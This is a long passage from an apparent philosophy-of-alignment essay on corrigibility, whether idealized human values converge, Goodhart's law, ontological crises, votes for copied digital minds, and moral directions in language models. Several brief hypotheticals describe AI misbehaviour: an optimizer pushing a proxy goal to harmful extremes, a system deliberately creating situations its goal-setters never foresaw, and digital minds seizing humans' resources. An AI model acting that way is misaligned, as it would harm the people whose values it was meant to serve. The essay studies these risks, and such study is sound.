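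Hudson's results also clarify the dispute about whether corrigibility is anti-natural. The transformation shows that an agent can have a well-defined goal and still accept correction. But if the agent has a wide enough choice of actions, any goal that also lets people interrupt an action halfway through must be non-consequentialist, meaning that it scores actions without regard to their actual consequences. This supports the claim that a ranking of end states can't express corrigibility. It is still unknown whether training would reliably produce such an unusual goal in a highly capable system.

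### Corrigible to whom, and when?

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, has asked to whom an agent should be corrigible, and when. If Nadia tells an assistant at noon to keep her phone locked after eleven that night, then at midnight tells it to unlock the phone, it has to disobey one of her orders. Similar conflicts arise between a company's directors and its engineers, or between an AI system's developer and its users. Harms deals with the last conflict by treating only the developer as the principal, so the system helps users only as the developer has instructed.

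A concept can be natural even if it leaves such a choice open. "Obeys", for example, is a clear concept even though we have to say who obeys whom. Once developers have named a principal and specified how she gives orders, observers could agree about whether an agent is obstructing her.

Armstrong's harder cases are those in which the agent can't avoid influencing what its principal wants. Suppose a student asks an assistant whether to study music or engineering, and the assistant can predict that she will come to love whichever subject it describes first. Even if it mentioned both in one sentence, one would come first. If it refused to answer, she would ask her father, who always recommends engineering. Yudkowsky accepts that a corrigible agent may sometimes have no corrigible action available and can only say so. But if the assistant said only that, the student would still go to her father,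 so it could understand corrigibility perfectly and not know what to do.

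## Testing whether idealized values converge

To advise the student about music and engineering, an assistant might ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. Many philosophers think this is the right question for anyone. People's present wants include habits, mistakes and contradictions, but their idealized values (what they would value with more information, clearer thinking and reflection) could still be well defined. If so, human values might be a natural abstraction even though nobody could infer them from what people want now.

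### From ideal advisers to extrapolated volition

Richard Brandt suggested testing a desire by asking whether it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) explains as thorough criticism by facts and logic. Such tests face a problem called the conditional fallacy. Giving a person full information changes her situation, so her informed self may not want things that would help her as she is. If Nadia is lost in a strange city, a map would help her, but a fully informed Nadia would know every street and wouldn't want one.

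Peter Railton avoided this in 1986 by turning the informed self into an adviser. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), quotes the key passage, in which a person A becomes A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no errors in choosing means to his ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. The informed Nadia would want the lost Nadia to look for a map. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts of a person's good. Murphy (1999) notes that these theories describe the ideal conditions differently. For example, Railton's adviser has full information, while Brandt's test requires only established facts.

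In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method of reflection in which a person starts from the judgments she is most confident about and looks for principles that would explain them. Suppose she thinks that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and that distance makes no moral difference. These views conflict, so she has to give up at least one. She revises her judgments and principles until they fit together, a result Rawls called reflective equilibrium. He left open whether different people would reach the same one.

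In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied idealization to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred wants.

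Under this proposal, the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, taking into account how strong and settled the wishes are, and leaves options open elsewhere. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or call a programmer.

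### Comparing one run with another

We can use the redundancy condition to test whether idealized values are well defined. A run is one complete way of idealizing a person. Runs can differ in the order of the arguments, the experiences they add and who gives the advice. We treat each run as one observation and test how well it predicts the others.

Suppose every run leaves Nadia either a vegetarian or a contented meat eater, and 95 runs out of 100 reach the same result. An observer who starts with no idea which result is more common and sees one run can be 95% sure that its result is the more common one. That leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, the same amount that was left about Nadia's honesty after one context with a 5% error. Two runs picked at random will agree about 90% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

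Now suppose the result depends on two arguments, one about the suffering of farm animals and one about the place of meat in family life. Whichever Nadia hears first persuades her and makes the other seem weak, so the runs split evenly. If an observer can't tell the order from the record of a run, seeing Nadia become a vegetarian leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the next run. If the observer can tell the order and knows that it matters, they can work out the rule and predict every other run. That rule would be a natural latent, but it describes how Nadia responds to arguments, not whether she values meat or animals more. Anyone applying the test must therefore check that the runs agree on values and not just on a rule for producing them.

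Runs can also agree for reasons other than Nadia's values. If the same persuasive adviser conducts all 100, their agreement may reflect the adviser's opinions instead. Comparing batches of runs conducted by different advisers can separate the two, just as watching Nadia on different days can separate her honesty from her mood.

However, pooling runs may not uncover an existing attitude the way pooling days does. A bad mood hides an attitude that Nadia already has, but an argument she hears early in a run may help to form one. If 70 runs out of 100 end in vegetarianism, a larger sample will give a more precise estimate of that proportion, but it won't show that the other 30 are mistakes. The proportion also depends on which runs we include. Adding some in which Nadia spends a month on a farm could change it a lot.

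Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in what someone would want "spread", which corresponds roughly to disagreement between runs. He distinguishes it from "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The test measures only spread. All 100 runs could agree on something Nadia would find incomprehensible.

### Lives that one adviser can't compare

An ideal adviser has to know what each of Nadia's possible lives would be like, such as life as a nun or as a stand-up comedian. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that any single mind could know all of this.

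Sobel considered an adviser who lives the lives one after another. Someone who remembers ten years of nightclubs can't experience the convent the way a woman who has known little else does, so each life distorts the adviser's knowledge of the next. Sobel also considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting another and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering that prayer once mattered deeply is different from caring deeply about it now, and the adviser still needs some standpoint from which to compare the two lives.

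What people can appreciate depends on what they are like, so Rosati worried that an adviser who could appreciate every life might be so unlike Nadia that she could reasonably ask why its preferences should count for her. Railton's approach helps a little, because the adviser chooses for Nadia's circumstances, not its own. But Sobel worried that such an adviser might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and might even think Nadia would be better off dead.

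One reply is that people already compare lives that they can't hold in mind together. A woman who has been both a nurse and a teacher can give her niece useful advice about the two jobs. Another reply is that a theory of a person's good should be no more precise than its subject. We would distrust a theory of heaps that gave an exact minimum number of grains, and there may likewise be no exact answer to whether someone would be better off in a convent or on the stage. Both replies are reasonable, but they support only the idea of an adviser who can reject clearly bad lives. They give little reason to expect every run to produce the same complete ranking.

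Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's account will have difficulty meeting all its goals.

### Choosing how to idealize

In 2021, Carlsmith raised a problem that would remain even if an adviser could compare every life. On the theories he examines, the result of idealizing Nadia is what makes something valuable for her, so we can't choose an idealization procedure by checking which one gives the right answer. If her values were written somewhere in her brain, as a programmer might write "maximize paperclips" into a robot, we could give her more knowledge while keeping those values fixed. But we could also read the values directly, so we wouldn't need to idealize her.

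Giving people full information can change their values as well as correct mistakes such as Fred's. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learned that it would convert her too would call this brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Runs that include the novel would reach different results from runs that omit it, and she couldn't decide which to trust by counting them.

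Full information could also change people beyond recognition. Joe Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something Carlsmith can't understand, and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he has to decide now whether to trust galaxy Joe.

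We might let people's own attitudes determine the procedure for idealizing their values. But Nadia may be torn between several procedures today, and if we use the one she favours now, she could never discover that it was a bad one. Using the one she would favour after idealization is circular, and someone brainwashed by a cult might well endorse the cult's methods. We could also always check a procedure against a longer one. If ten copies of Nadia thinking for a thousand years would settle her values, it is hard to see why a hundred copies thinking for a million years shouldn't overrule them.

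Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are better seen as possible advisers than as authorities. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

### How much agreement is enough?

The best reply to these objections is that partial agreement may be enough. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else. One defender of Yudkowsky's proposal imagined 1,000 copies of a thoughtful person living together in comfort and debating what an AI should do until a large majority supported a plan. Slightly different versions of this debate might produce different plans, but the defender would be content with one picked at random and thought it would be far better than a universe of paperclips.

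A small model from another online discussion shows when this reply works. Of six possible outcomes, *a* to *f*, Ann prefers *a*, then *b*, then *c*. Ben ranks those three in the opposite order, but both regard *d*, *e* and *f* as much worse. They agree about which group of outcomes is better, although no single outcome is best for both. A critic objected that one of the two might be a flatworm, whose ideal world a human would not enjoy. The reply therefore works only if the differences within the better group are small. If Ann scores *a*, *b* and *c* at 100, 90 and 80 and the rest at 0, she loses little by accepting any of the three. If she scores them at 100, 10 and 5, she loses a lot by accepting *b* or *c*.

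Another reply is to let people choose their own procedures. Nadia could reflect with friends, a priest or an AI adviser, and stop whenever she liked. Since she approves each step, she needn't fear that a stranger like galaxy Joe will overrule her. One reader of Carlsmith's essay added that people who are unsure of their values gain most from open-ended reflection, while people with firm convictions could lose something they care about. But Nadia might choose a procedure that never exposes her mistakes. And if people choose different procedures, we have less reason to expect them to reach the same values.

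*CEV*, a critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that people differ more in their abstract ideals than in how they think about concrete, immediate matters, so agreement becomes harder the further we extrapolate. It therefore recommends working out what humanity collectively wants now and extrapolating from that. This would preserve more agreement, but it would also build present errors into the starting point. In 1700, for example, it would have meant starting from the values of a world in which most societies accepted slavery.

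### Would different people end up in the same place?

Those who expect different people's idealized values to converge point out that we have similar brains and a common evolutionary history. Full information and better reasoning should also remove disagreements that come from mistakes. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that we have some reason to expect the desires of fully rational people to converge. Sobel thinks this is unlikely, although he still holds that a person's idealized desires determine what is good for her.

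Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that shared human nature isn't enough to ensure that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be moved to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people with very different outlooks value health, wealth and freedom, but point out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants people to feel pleasure and someone who wants them to get what they want can both support hospitals today. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for uniform bliss in which people have hardly any wants left, and the second would consider that a disaster.

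Moorhouse and MacAskill also think present agreement is weak evidence that values will converge, because people have reflected so little. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after walking 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart on average.

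The random walk assumes that nothing pulls people together, which optimists dispute. Suppose that each step of reflection moves a person one unit in a random direction, but that shared human nature first closes 10% of the gap between her and some common point. The typical distance between two people then levels off at about √(2/(1 − 0.9²)), or 3.2 units. Without the pull, it is about 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. The random walk therefore shows that people whose values are close now won't necessarily agree later, but whether they drift apart depends on how strong the pull is.

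Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought give a separate reason to think the pull toward convergence is weak. Even if two people became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, they would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain most of it and which kinds of brain or machine produce it best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there are no objective moral facts, shared human preferences are far too weak to settle all this. They compare reaching such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

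The haystack comparison depends on their view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If many futures would be nearly as good as the best one, the rough agreement between Ann and Ben would be enough. The argument is also weaker against the claim that the concept of human values is natural, because observers can share a concept accurate enough for most predictions without agreeing on the best possible experience.

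Some readers of the essay replied that after reflection they would want other people, especially people like themselves, to get what those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill liken this to a six-year-old's certainty that he and his classmate will be best friends forever. They put more hope in bargaining. For example, people with ordinary tastes could keep the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness, used the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted without changing its values. Bargaining works less well when groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes, such as worshipping different gods. Someone could also exploit the system by threatening to create things that others hate.

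The follow-up, Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), points out that someone who gives a great future a low probability may be unsure whether it is almost impossible or very easy to reach. Similarly, someone who gives convergence a probability of 50% may think that either nearly all runs would agree or hardly any would, without knowing which. They would learn a lot from even a few independent runs. Someone who expects runs to split evenly between two sets of values would learn much less.

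### Discovery, shared psychology or pressure

Even if people's values converged, we would need to know why. People might be discovering moral facts, which other minds that reason well could discover too. They might have similar psychologies, in which case only creatures like them would agree. Or they might be giving in to pressure, and then their agreement should follow power and trade and could disappear when these change.

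Many people expect humans to converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought consider this less likely than either broad convergence or almost none. They argue that if shared preferences are too weak to make humans agree, agreement would have to come from something outside human psychology, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and this would probably lead other minds to agree too. This reasoning is sound for the exact agreement they have in mind, but rough agreement, for instance that torture is bad, could easily come from human psychology alone.

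Discovering moral truths also wouldn't guarantee better conduct. If believing a moral truth always motivates people to some extent, they may avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and not change their behavior.

Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and equality for women. Much of this change followed pressure, so it is weaker evidence of moral discovery than it first appears. Britain pushed many countries to abolish the slave trade and slavery. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president reported a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely, so we can't tell from the sincerity of a belief today whether pressure first produced it.

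Another explanation is that liberal values help industrial economies grow. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an undated working draft, uses the term "power convergence" for a similar possibility, in which civilizations come to share whatever values bring them wealth, technology or population. The draft treats this as a bad way to converge, since the values that win may have little to do with the correct ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a trend with economic causes might end once human labour lost its economic value.

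Hindsight also makes progress look more impressive than it is. We judge the past by the values that history has given us, so history naturally seems to have been moving toward them. Forethought borrows a comparison from Douglas Hofstadter, in which someone on a beach at sunset sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at her and thinks how lucky she is to be standing there. Values may not even be converging now. Forethought cites, without having checked it, research by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) that found a growing gap over 40 years between Western countries and others on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

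If we treat societies as runs, most of those in recent history aren't independent, as the test requires, because they traded with, conquered and copied one another. The Americas and Eurasia come closer, since they had almost no contact for more than 10,000 years. Both had slavery when Europeans reached the Americas in 1492. So even agreement between independent societies may only show that their people faced the same temptation.

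Better evidence of discovery would come from changes that powerful people made freely and against their own interests. Railton thought that the discontent of groups whose interests a society neglects pushes its norms towards taking everyone's interests into account. This helps explain why many movements for equal rights succeeded, but it doesn't help those who are unable to protest. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, has made the lives of farmed animals worse. If societies with little influence on one another all gave up factory farming even though it left them worse off, pressure from the neglected group would be a poor explanation. Shared human sympathy would still be a good one, and we can't rule it out using history, because every society on record is human.

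## Testing normative concepts outside ordinary human experience

So far, every person has had one body, a lifespan of about a century at most and no way to make copies of themselves. People formed their concepts of fairness, happiness and equality under these conditions. Even if everyone agreed about those concepts after reflection, we might not know how to apply them where these conditions don't hold. Similarly, a natural latent may have no definite value in a case unlike the observations it summarizes.

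### Words with open texture

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined confirming that there was a cat next door by seeing it, stroking it and hearing it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that neither the facts about the animal nor past use of the word "cat" settles which it is. Waismann called this feature of words open texture and thought most empirical concepts had it.

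He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we know which men are doubtful cases and could settle them by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. We can't settle every case of "cat" this way, because we would have to foresee every odd thing an animal might do. A purple blegg falls between two familiar clusters, whereas the gigantic cat differs from other cats in a way nobody had considered.

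Scientists can sometimes settle such cases. Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Chemists today would count the protons in its atoms. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes him for not clearly separating what our words mean from what we know, and the gold example is open to that criticism.

"Mother" is a better example for normative concepts, because a mother has rights and duties. The woman who supplied the egg used to be the woman who gave birth, and she usually raised the child. Fertility treatment made it possible for three different women to do these things. English law treats the woman who gives birth as the mother. In 1993 the California Supreme Court ruled that the mother was the woman who had supplied the egg, rather than the surrogate, because she had intended to raise the child. The two legal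 systems had agreed on almost every earlier case, so their shared concept of a mother did not determine who the mother was in these new cases.

Shapiro and Roberts don't regard open texture as a defect, since a word only has to be clear in the situations where people use it. This standard is sensible for conversation, but it is less reassuring if developers give a powerful AI system a goal that uses the word, because the system may deliberately create situations that nobody had in mind.

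### Measures of a good life that come apart

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) begins with the fact that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. He thinks happiness is similar. Scandinavians score highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin Americans when people report positive emotions, and Africans when people say how meaningful their lives are. Yet everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. A child who learns the word "happy" from such easy cases cannot tell which measure it refers to.

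Suppose Mr Red gives life satisfaction twice as much weight as positive emotion, while Ms Green does the reverse. If both measures follow normal distributions and their correlation is 0.9, Red and Green will rank two randomly chosen people differently only about 5% of the time. Most of those cases will be close, so each may think the other was just careless.

We can also work out what to expect at the extremes. Standard deviations measure how far a score is from average, relative to the usual spread. If someone is x standard deviations above average on one measure and the correlation is r, then on the other measure

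expected score = rx, with a spread of √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.9 and x = 5, the expected score is 4.5 and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. About one person in 3.5 million scores above 5 on a given measure. Someone who scores exactly 5 on satisfaction has about a one in eight chance of scoring at least 5 on positive emotion too. The most satisfied person in a large country is therefore almost certainly very cheerful, though probably not the most cheerful.

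With a correlation of 0.9, an optimizer that cared only about satisfaction would do little harm. If it selected equally hard on the average of the two measures, it could expect about 4.87 on each, instead of 5 on one and 4.5 on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this kind of loss regressional Goodhart. Any imperfect measure causes some loss of this kind. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control.

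But the calculation depends on the correlation. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* argues that meaning and positive emotion may be negatively correlated, because people often find meaning in a hard struggle. It quotes the head of a start-up who finds the stress almost unbearable and the work inspiring. If the correlation were −0.5, someone 5 standard deviations above average on meaning would have an expected score of −2.5 on positive emotion. The essay adds that nobody can survey every way of living, so people can choose examples that support any pattern they like. Even a perfectly measured correlation would describe only the kinds of lives people have led so far.

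### Optimizing beyond the familiar range

The loss can be far greater when an optimizer leaves the range in which people observed the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. It can happen because the measure was a simplification that worked only within that range, or because different rules apply outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

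Suppose that spending h hours with friends adds 10h − h² points to the value of a day, but researchers have studied only people who spend up to two hours. If those people are spread evenly over the range, the correlation between hours and value is 0.998. A straight line fitted to the data predicts that 12 hours will add about 97 points, but the true figure is −24. An optimizer that relied on the line would make people's days worse despite the high correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this kind of failure, extremal Goodhart, is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

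Large errors in a measure can also make strong optimization harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure equal to the true goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the highest scores can be negatively correlated with the goal. Suppose a happiness survey is usually accurate, but a fault adds 100 points, more than any real difference between people, to one score in 10,000. The people with the top 1% of scores will mostly be happy, but those with the top 0.01% will be the people whose scores were faulty, who are no happier than average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimizing the measure this far as "actively harmful".

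Carlsmith considers extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. The argument is that if a slightly wrong goal stops being correlated with the right one across a vast range of possibilities, pursuing it to the limit should produce a world no better than a random one. But Carlsmith points out that the argument still needs an account of when and why the correlation would disappear. It also places no limit on how small the difference in goals can be, so it could also apply to two people whose values differ slightly. For example, negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with classical utilitarians today, but with unlimited power they might prefer an empty universe to one full of bliss.

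Alexander doubted that "tails" was the right metaphor for this. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, but a religious believer would consider a universe of euphoric nerve tissue an abomination, not the second-best outcome. Alexander preferred to compare moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then end up on opposite sides of it. Passengers can't tell from the shared stretch which line they are on. Similarly, if moral theories agree that theft is wrong and charity is good, that is almost no evidence that they would agree about how to use a galaxy.

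### When the terms of a goal no longer fit

Red and Green can still measure satisfaction and positive emotion when the two no longer occur together. A goal can also fail because it refers to things that don't appear in a better description of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer know which states of the room satisfy its goal.

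De Blanc tested a possible solution on a simple example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five. A program looks for the translation between the two descriptions that lets each predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and matched the new middle position about equally to the two old middle positions.

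The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end. But if its goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the new second position would be worth 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. The translation depends only on how the agent can move and what it can see, so it doesn't show whether the programmers would have wanted the middle position to be worth half a point. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

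Human values may have a similar problem. A commenter on Alexander's essay recalled Wei Dai's example of a robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and has the goal that none of them be blue. The world isn't a grid, so it's unclear what the robot's goal is. Someone who cares about the total happiness in the universe would have the same problem if there were no such quantity.

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the broader problem of moving to a new model in which an old idea no longer has a clear meaning. Under the ideal gas law, a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure are the same case, but more accurate equations distinguish them. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal distinguished splintering from meeting unfamiliar cases. A program trained only on black cats and white dogs may label a white cat a dog, even though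 its categories have not changed.

Armstrong thinks it is more useful to study each transition as it arises than to look for a moral theory that works in every possible universe. People extend their moral rules in this way, and an AI system could treat splintering as a reason to be cautious or ask for guidance. That seems sensible, though the system might miss some cases, and the people it asked might not know the answer.

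### One vote each for minds that copy themselves

Sometimes a normative question has no answer even when everyone knows the facts and describes them in the same terms. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and 510 want a new road while 490 oppose it. One of the opponents is a digital mind with a human-like personality, and she makes 21 copies of herself. If each copy has a vote, the opponents win by 511 to 510. The copies think and feel just as she does, but it seems wrong that she can win the vote by buying computers to run them.

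Two purposes of "one person, one vote" are to give everyone whose interests are at stake a say and to prevent the rich from buying extra influence. These purposes seldom conflict in human elections, because raising a new voter takes many years and a lot of effort. They would conflict if minds could be copied. If every copy could vote, every mind would have an equal say, but a rich person could buy an election by making copies. If an original and her 21 copies shared one vote, nobody could buy influence this way, but each of the 22 minds would have only 1/22 of a vote.

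In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest asking what we would do if humans had the same abilities as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict how many they could have. If people could duplicate themselves, we would probably change constitutions to stop them winning elections with "voting-clones", perhaps by making them share their votes with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that rules we would accept for humans in such cases may also be acceptable for digital minds.

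This is a good test of whether a rule is biased against digital minds, but it doesn't tell us which rule to adopt. Suppose that after 20 years one copy is a judge in Norway and another runs a farm in Peru. They now differ as much as sisters do, and making them share one vote would seem unfair. We could give each copy a full vote after 18 years, but a rich and patient person could still create thousands of voters. Shulman and Bostrom also expect that economic pressure could lead people to delete and replace digital minds very often, and it's unclear whether a copy that might exist for only a week should vote on next year's budget.

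Equal treatment raises the same problem when dividing money. If the town divides £10 million equally among its 1,000 residents, each gets £10,000. If 99,000 digital minds also share the money, everyone gets £100. That might be enough for a digital mind to live on, but not for a human. If the town instead gives money to whoever would benefit most from it, nearly all of it may go to the digital minds, because they are cheap to keep alive.

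Nobody can answer these questions by studying the copies more closely, just as no further facts would settle who owes the debt in Parfit's case of the divided brain. Digital minds might also merge or share some memories, and then there may be no definite number of voters. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects to a later set of proposals by Bostrom and Shulman for this kind of reason. It argues that the proposals try to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although advanced AI will make the declaration's basic categories obsolete.

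### Do old patterns carry over?

Wentworth has a more optimistic answer based on the correspondence principle in physics, which says that a new theory must agree with the old one wherever the old one worked. He generalizes this to other patterns, arguing that if a pattern really held in some set of cases, new discoveries won't change that, and the pattern will usually extend to new cases in some form.

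Simultaneity is a good example. Before Einstein, physicists assumed that two events either happened at the same time or didn't. He showed that whether they did depends on how the observer is moving. People on a platform and people on a train going at 50 metres per second will disagree by less than a tenth of a billionth of a second about the timing of events 100 kilometres apart. The old concept was accurate enough for everything people had used it for, and with the new one we can also settle the other cases once we specify an observer.

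Temperature carried over even better. Mercury thermometers stop working at about −39°C, where mercury freezes, so nobody could have extended the concept by relying on them alone. Physicists now define temperature T by

1/T = ∂S/∂E

where S is a system's entropy, which depends on how many microscopic arrangements it could have, and E is its energy. The right-hand side is how quickly entropy rises as the system gains energy. This definition agrees with ordinary thermometers in the range where they work. It also applies to the faint radiation between galaxies, which has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Because it doesn't mention the movement of atoms, it also solves the problem of de Blanc's agent. Physicists had more than convenience to guide them, since heat flows from a hotter object to a colder one when they touch, and a definition that gave the wrong direction would have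 failed.

Honour did not carry over in this way. For an eighteenth-century European gentleman, it included keeping his word, paying his gambling debts, showing courage and fighting a duel if insulted. A man known to lack one of these was likely to lose his reputation for the rest. Today, an employee who reveals her company's crimes may show great courage by breaking a promise of secrecy, and people would disagree about whether she had acted honourably. Integrity, courage and reputation are all possible successors to the old concept, and no experiment like the one with heat can show which is right.

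Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky, who explains this difference by saying that reality "hits back" when we make wrong predictions but not when we choose a different goal. Boyd would partly disagree, since he thinks research into human needs can correct our moral concepts. Some moral concepts also extend easily to new cases. Nobody needed a new theory to see that torturing people with electricity was cruel, because the victims suffered as earlier victims had.

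Under the correspondence principle, any new rule for copied voters should give the same result as "one person, one vote" in a town where nobody makes copies. This rules out some bad answers, but several serious ones pass the test, including giving every copy a vote, making copies share one vote, and giving copies full votes after 18 years.

### What to do when a concept runs out

People can decide how to extend the concept, as the courts did with "mother". Shapiro and Roberts add that people can let a word have more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A decision gives people a rule to follow, but it doesn't show what the concept meant all along. If the town chooses a voting rule before there are thousands of copies, the minds most affected will have no say. If it waits, it will first have to decide whether the copies can vote on the rule.

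Another option is to stay within familiar cases. A commenter on Alexander's essay refused to answer extreme moral dilemmas and said we should try to keep the world in a state where they don't arise. A second commenter proposed giving an agent several goals that roughly agree about ordinary cases and having it choose the option whose worst score is highest. Suppose an ordinary future scores 10 on both of two goals, one plan scores 100 and −50, and another scores 12 and 11. The agent would choose the second plan. This method protects against extremal Goodhart only if at least one goal gives the dangerous plan a low score. Staying within familiar cases may also be impossible if one country permits copying and the others have to deal with the results.

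The remaining option is to go back to the reasons for having the concept, as Wentworth's farmer could do if his hens had no pecking order. If we want voting to protect everyone's interests and prevent people from buying power, we could give a group of copies one vote to share and protect each copy's life and property by law. This is often the best option, because people can agree about what a rule is for even when the rule gives no answer. But the reasons can have open texture too. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, and we would need to know that before counting the copy's interests.

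People who disagree about what equality requires may still be able to agree on what to do. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds that benefit from them far more efficiently, and giving digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the third option is about 99.99% as good as the second. They think it could also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Both sides could accept this division, though they would still need institutions that could keep the digital minds from taking the humans' share.

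## Reading the evidence from language models

All known societies are human, so researchers who want evidence from another kind of mind have turned to language models. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. After this stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further to act as a helpful assistant. Researchers can look inside the model for a "direction", a pattern of activity that grows stronger when, for example, the text describes something harmful.

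If a model represents "harmful" as a simple direction, a learner with limited memory can pick up the concept from human writing without anyone defining it. But a mind that had never seen such writing might not form the concept. Models also learn what "offside" means in football, and we wouldn't expect aliens who had never seen the game to have that concept.

Suppose an observer gives even odds to two hypotheses: that most capable minds would form the concept "harmful", and that the concept is peculiar to human psychology and culture. A model trained on human text would very probably learn the concept either way, with a chance of, say, 99% under the first hypothesis and 95% under the second. Finding a direction for "harmful" in the model then raises the probability of the first hypothesis only from 50% to 51%, whereas not finding one would have lowered it to 17%. Finding the direction in ten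 more models adds little evidence if they all learned from much the same text.

### Moral directions inside models

Researchers often find directions with a linear probe, a simple program that learns to separate two groups of texts using a weighted sum of the network's activity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses probes for the six "moral foundations" of a well-known psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe learns to distinguish sentences about one foundation from matched neutral sentences. Training one probe per foundation at each of 16 layers gives 96 directions per model.

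*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral foundations correspond to clearly separable directions, and that models learn during pretraining to separate them the same way people do when they label moral language. If so, the structure doesn't come only from later training to be a polite assistant.

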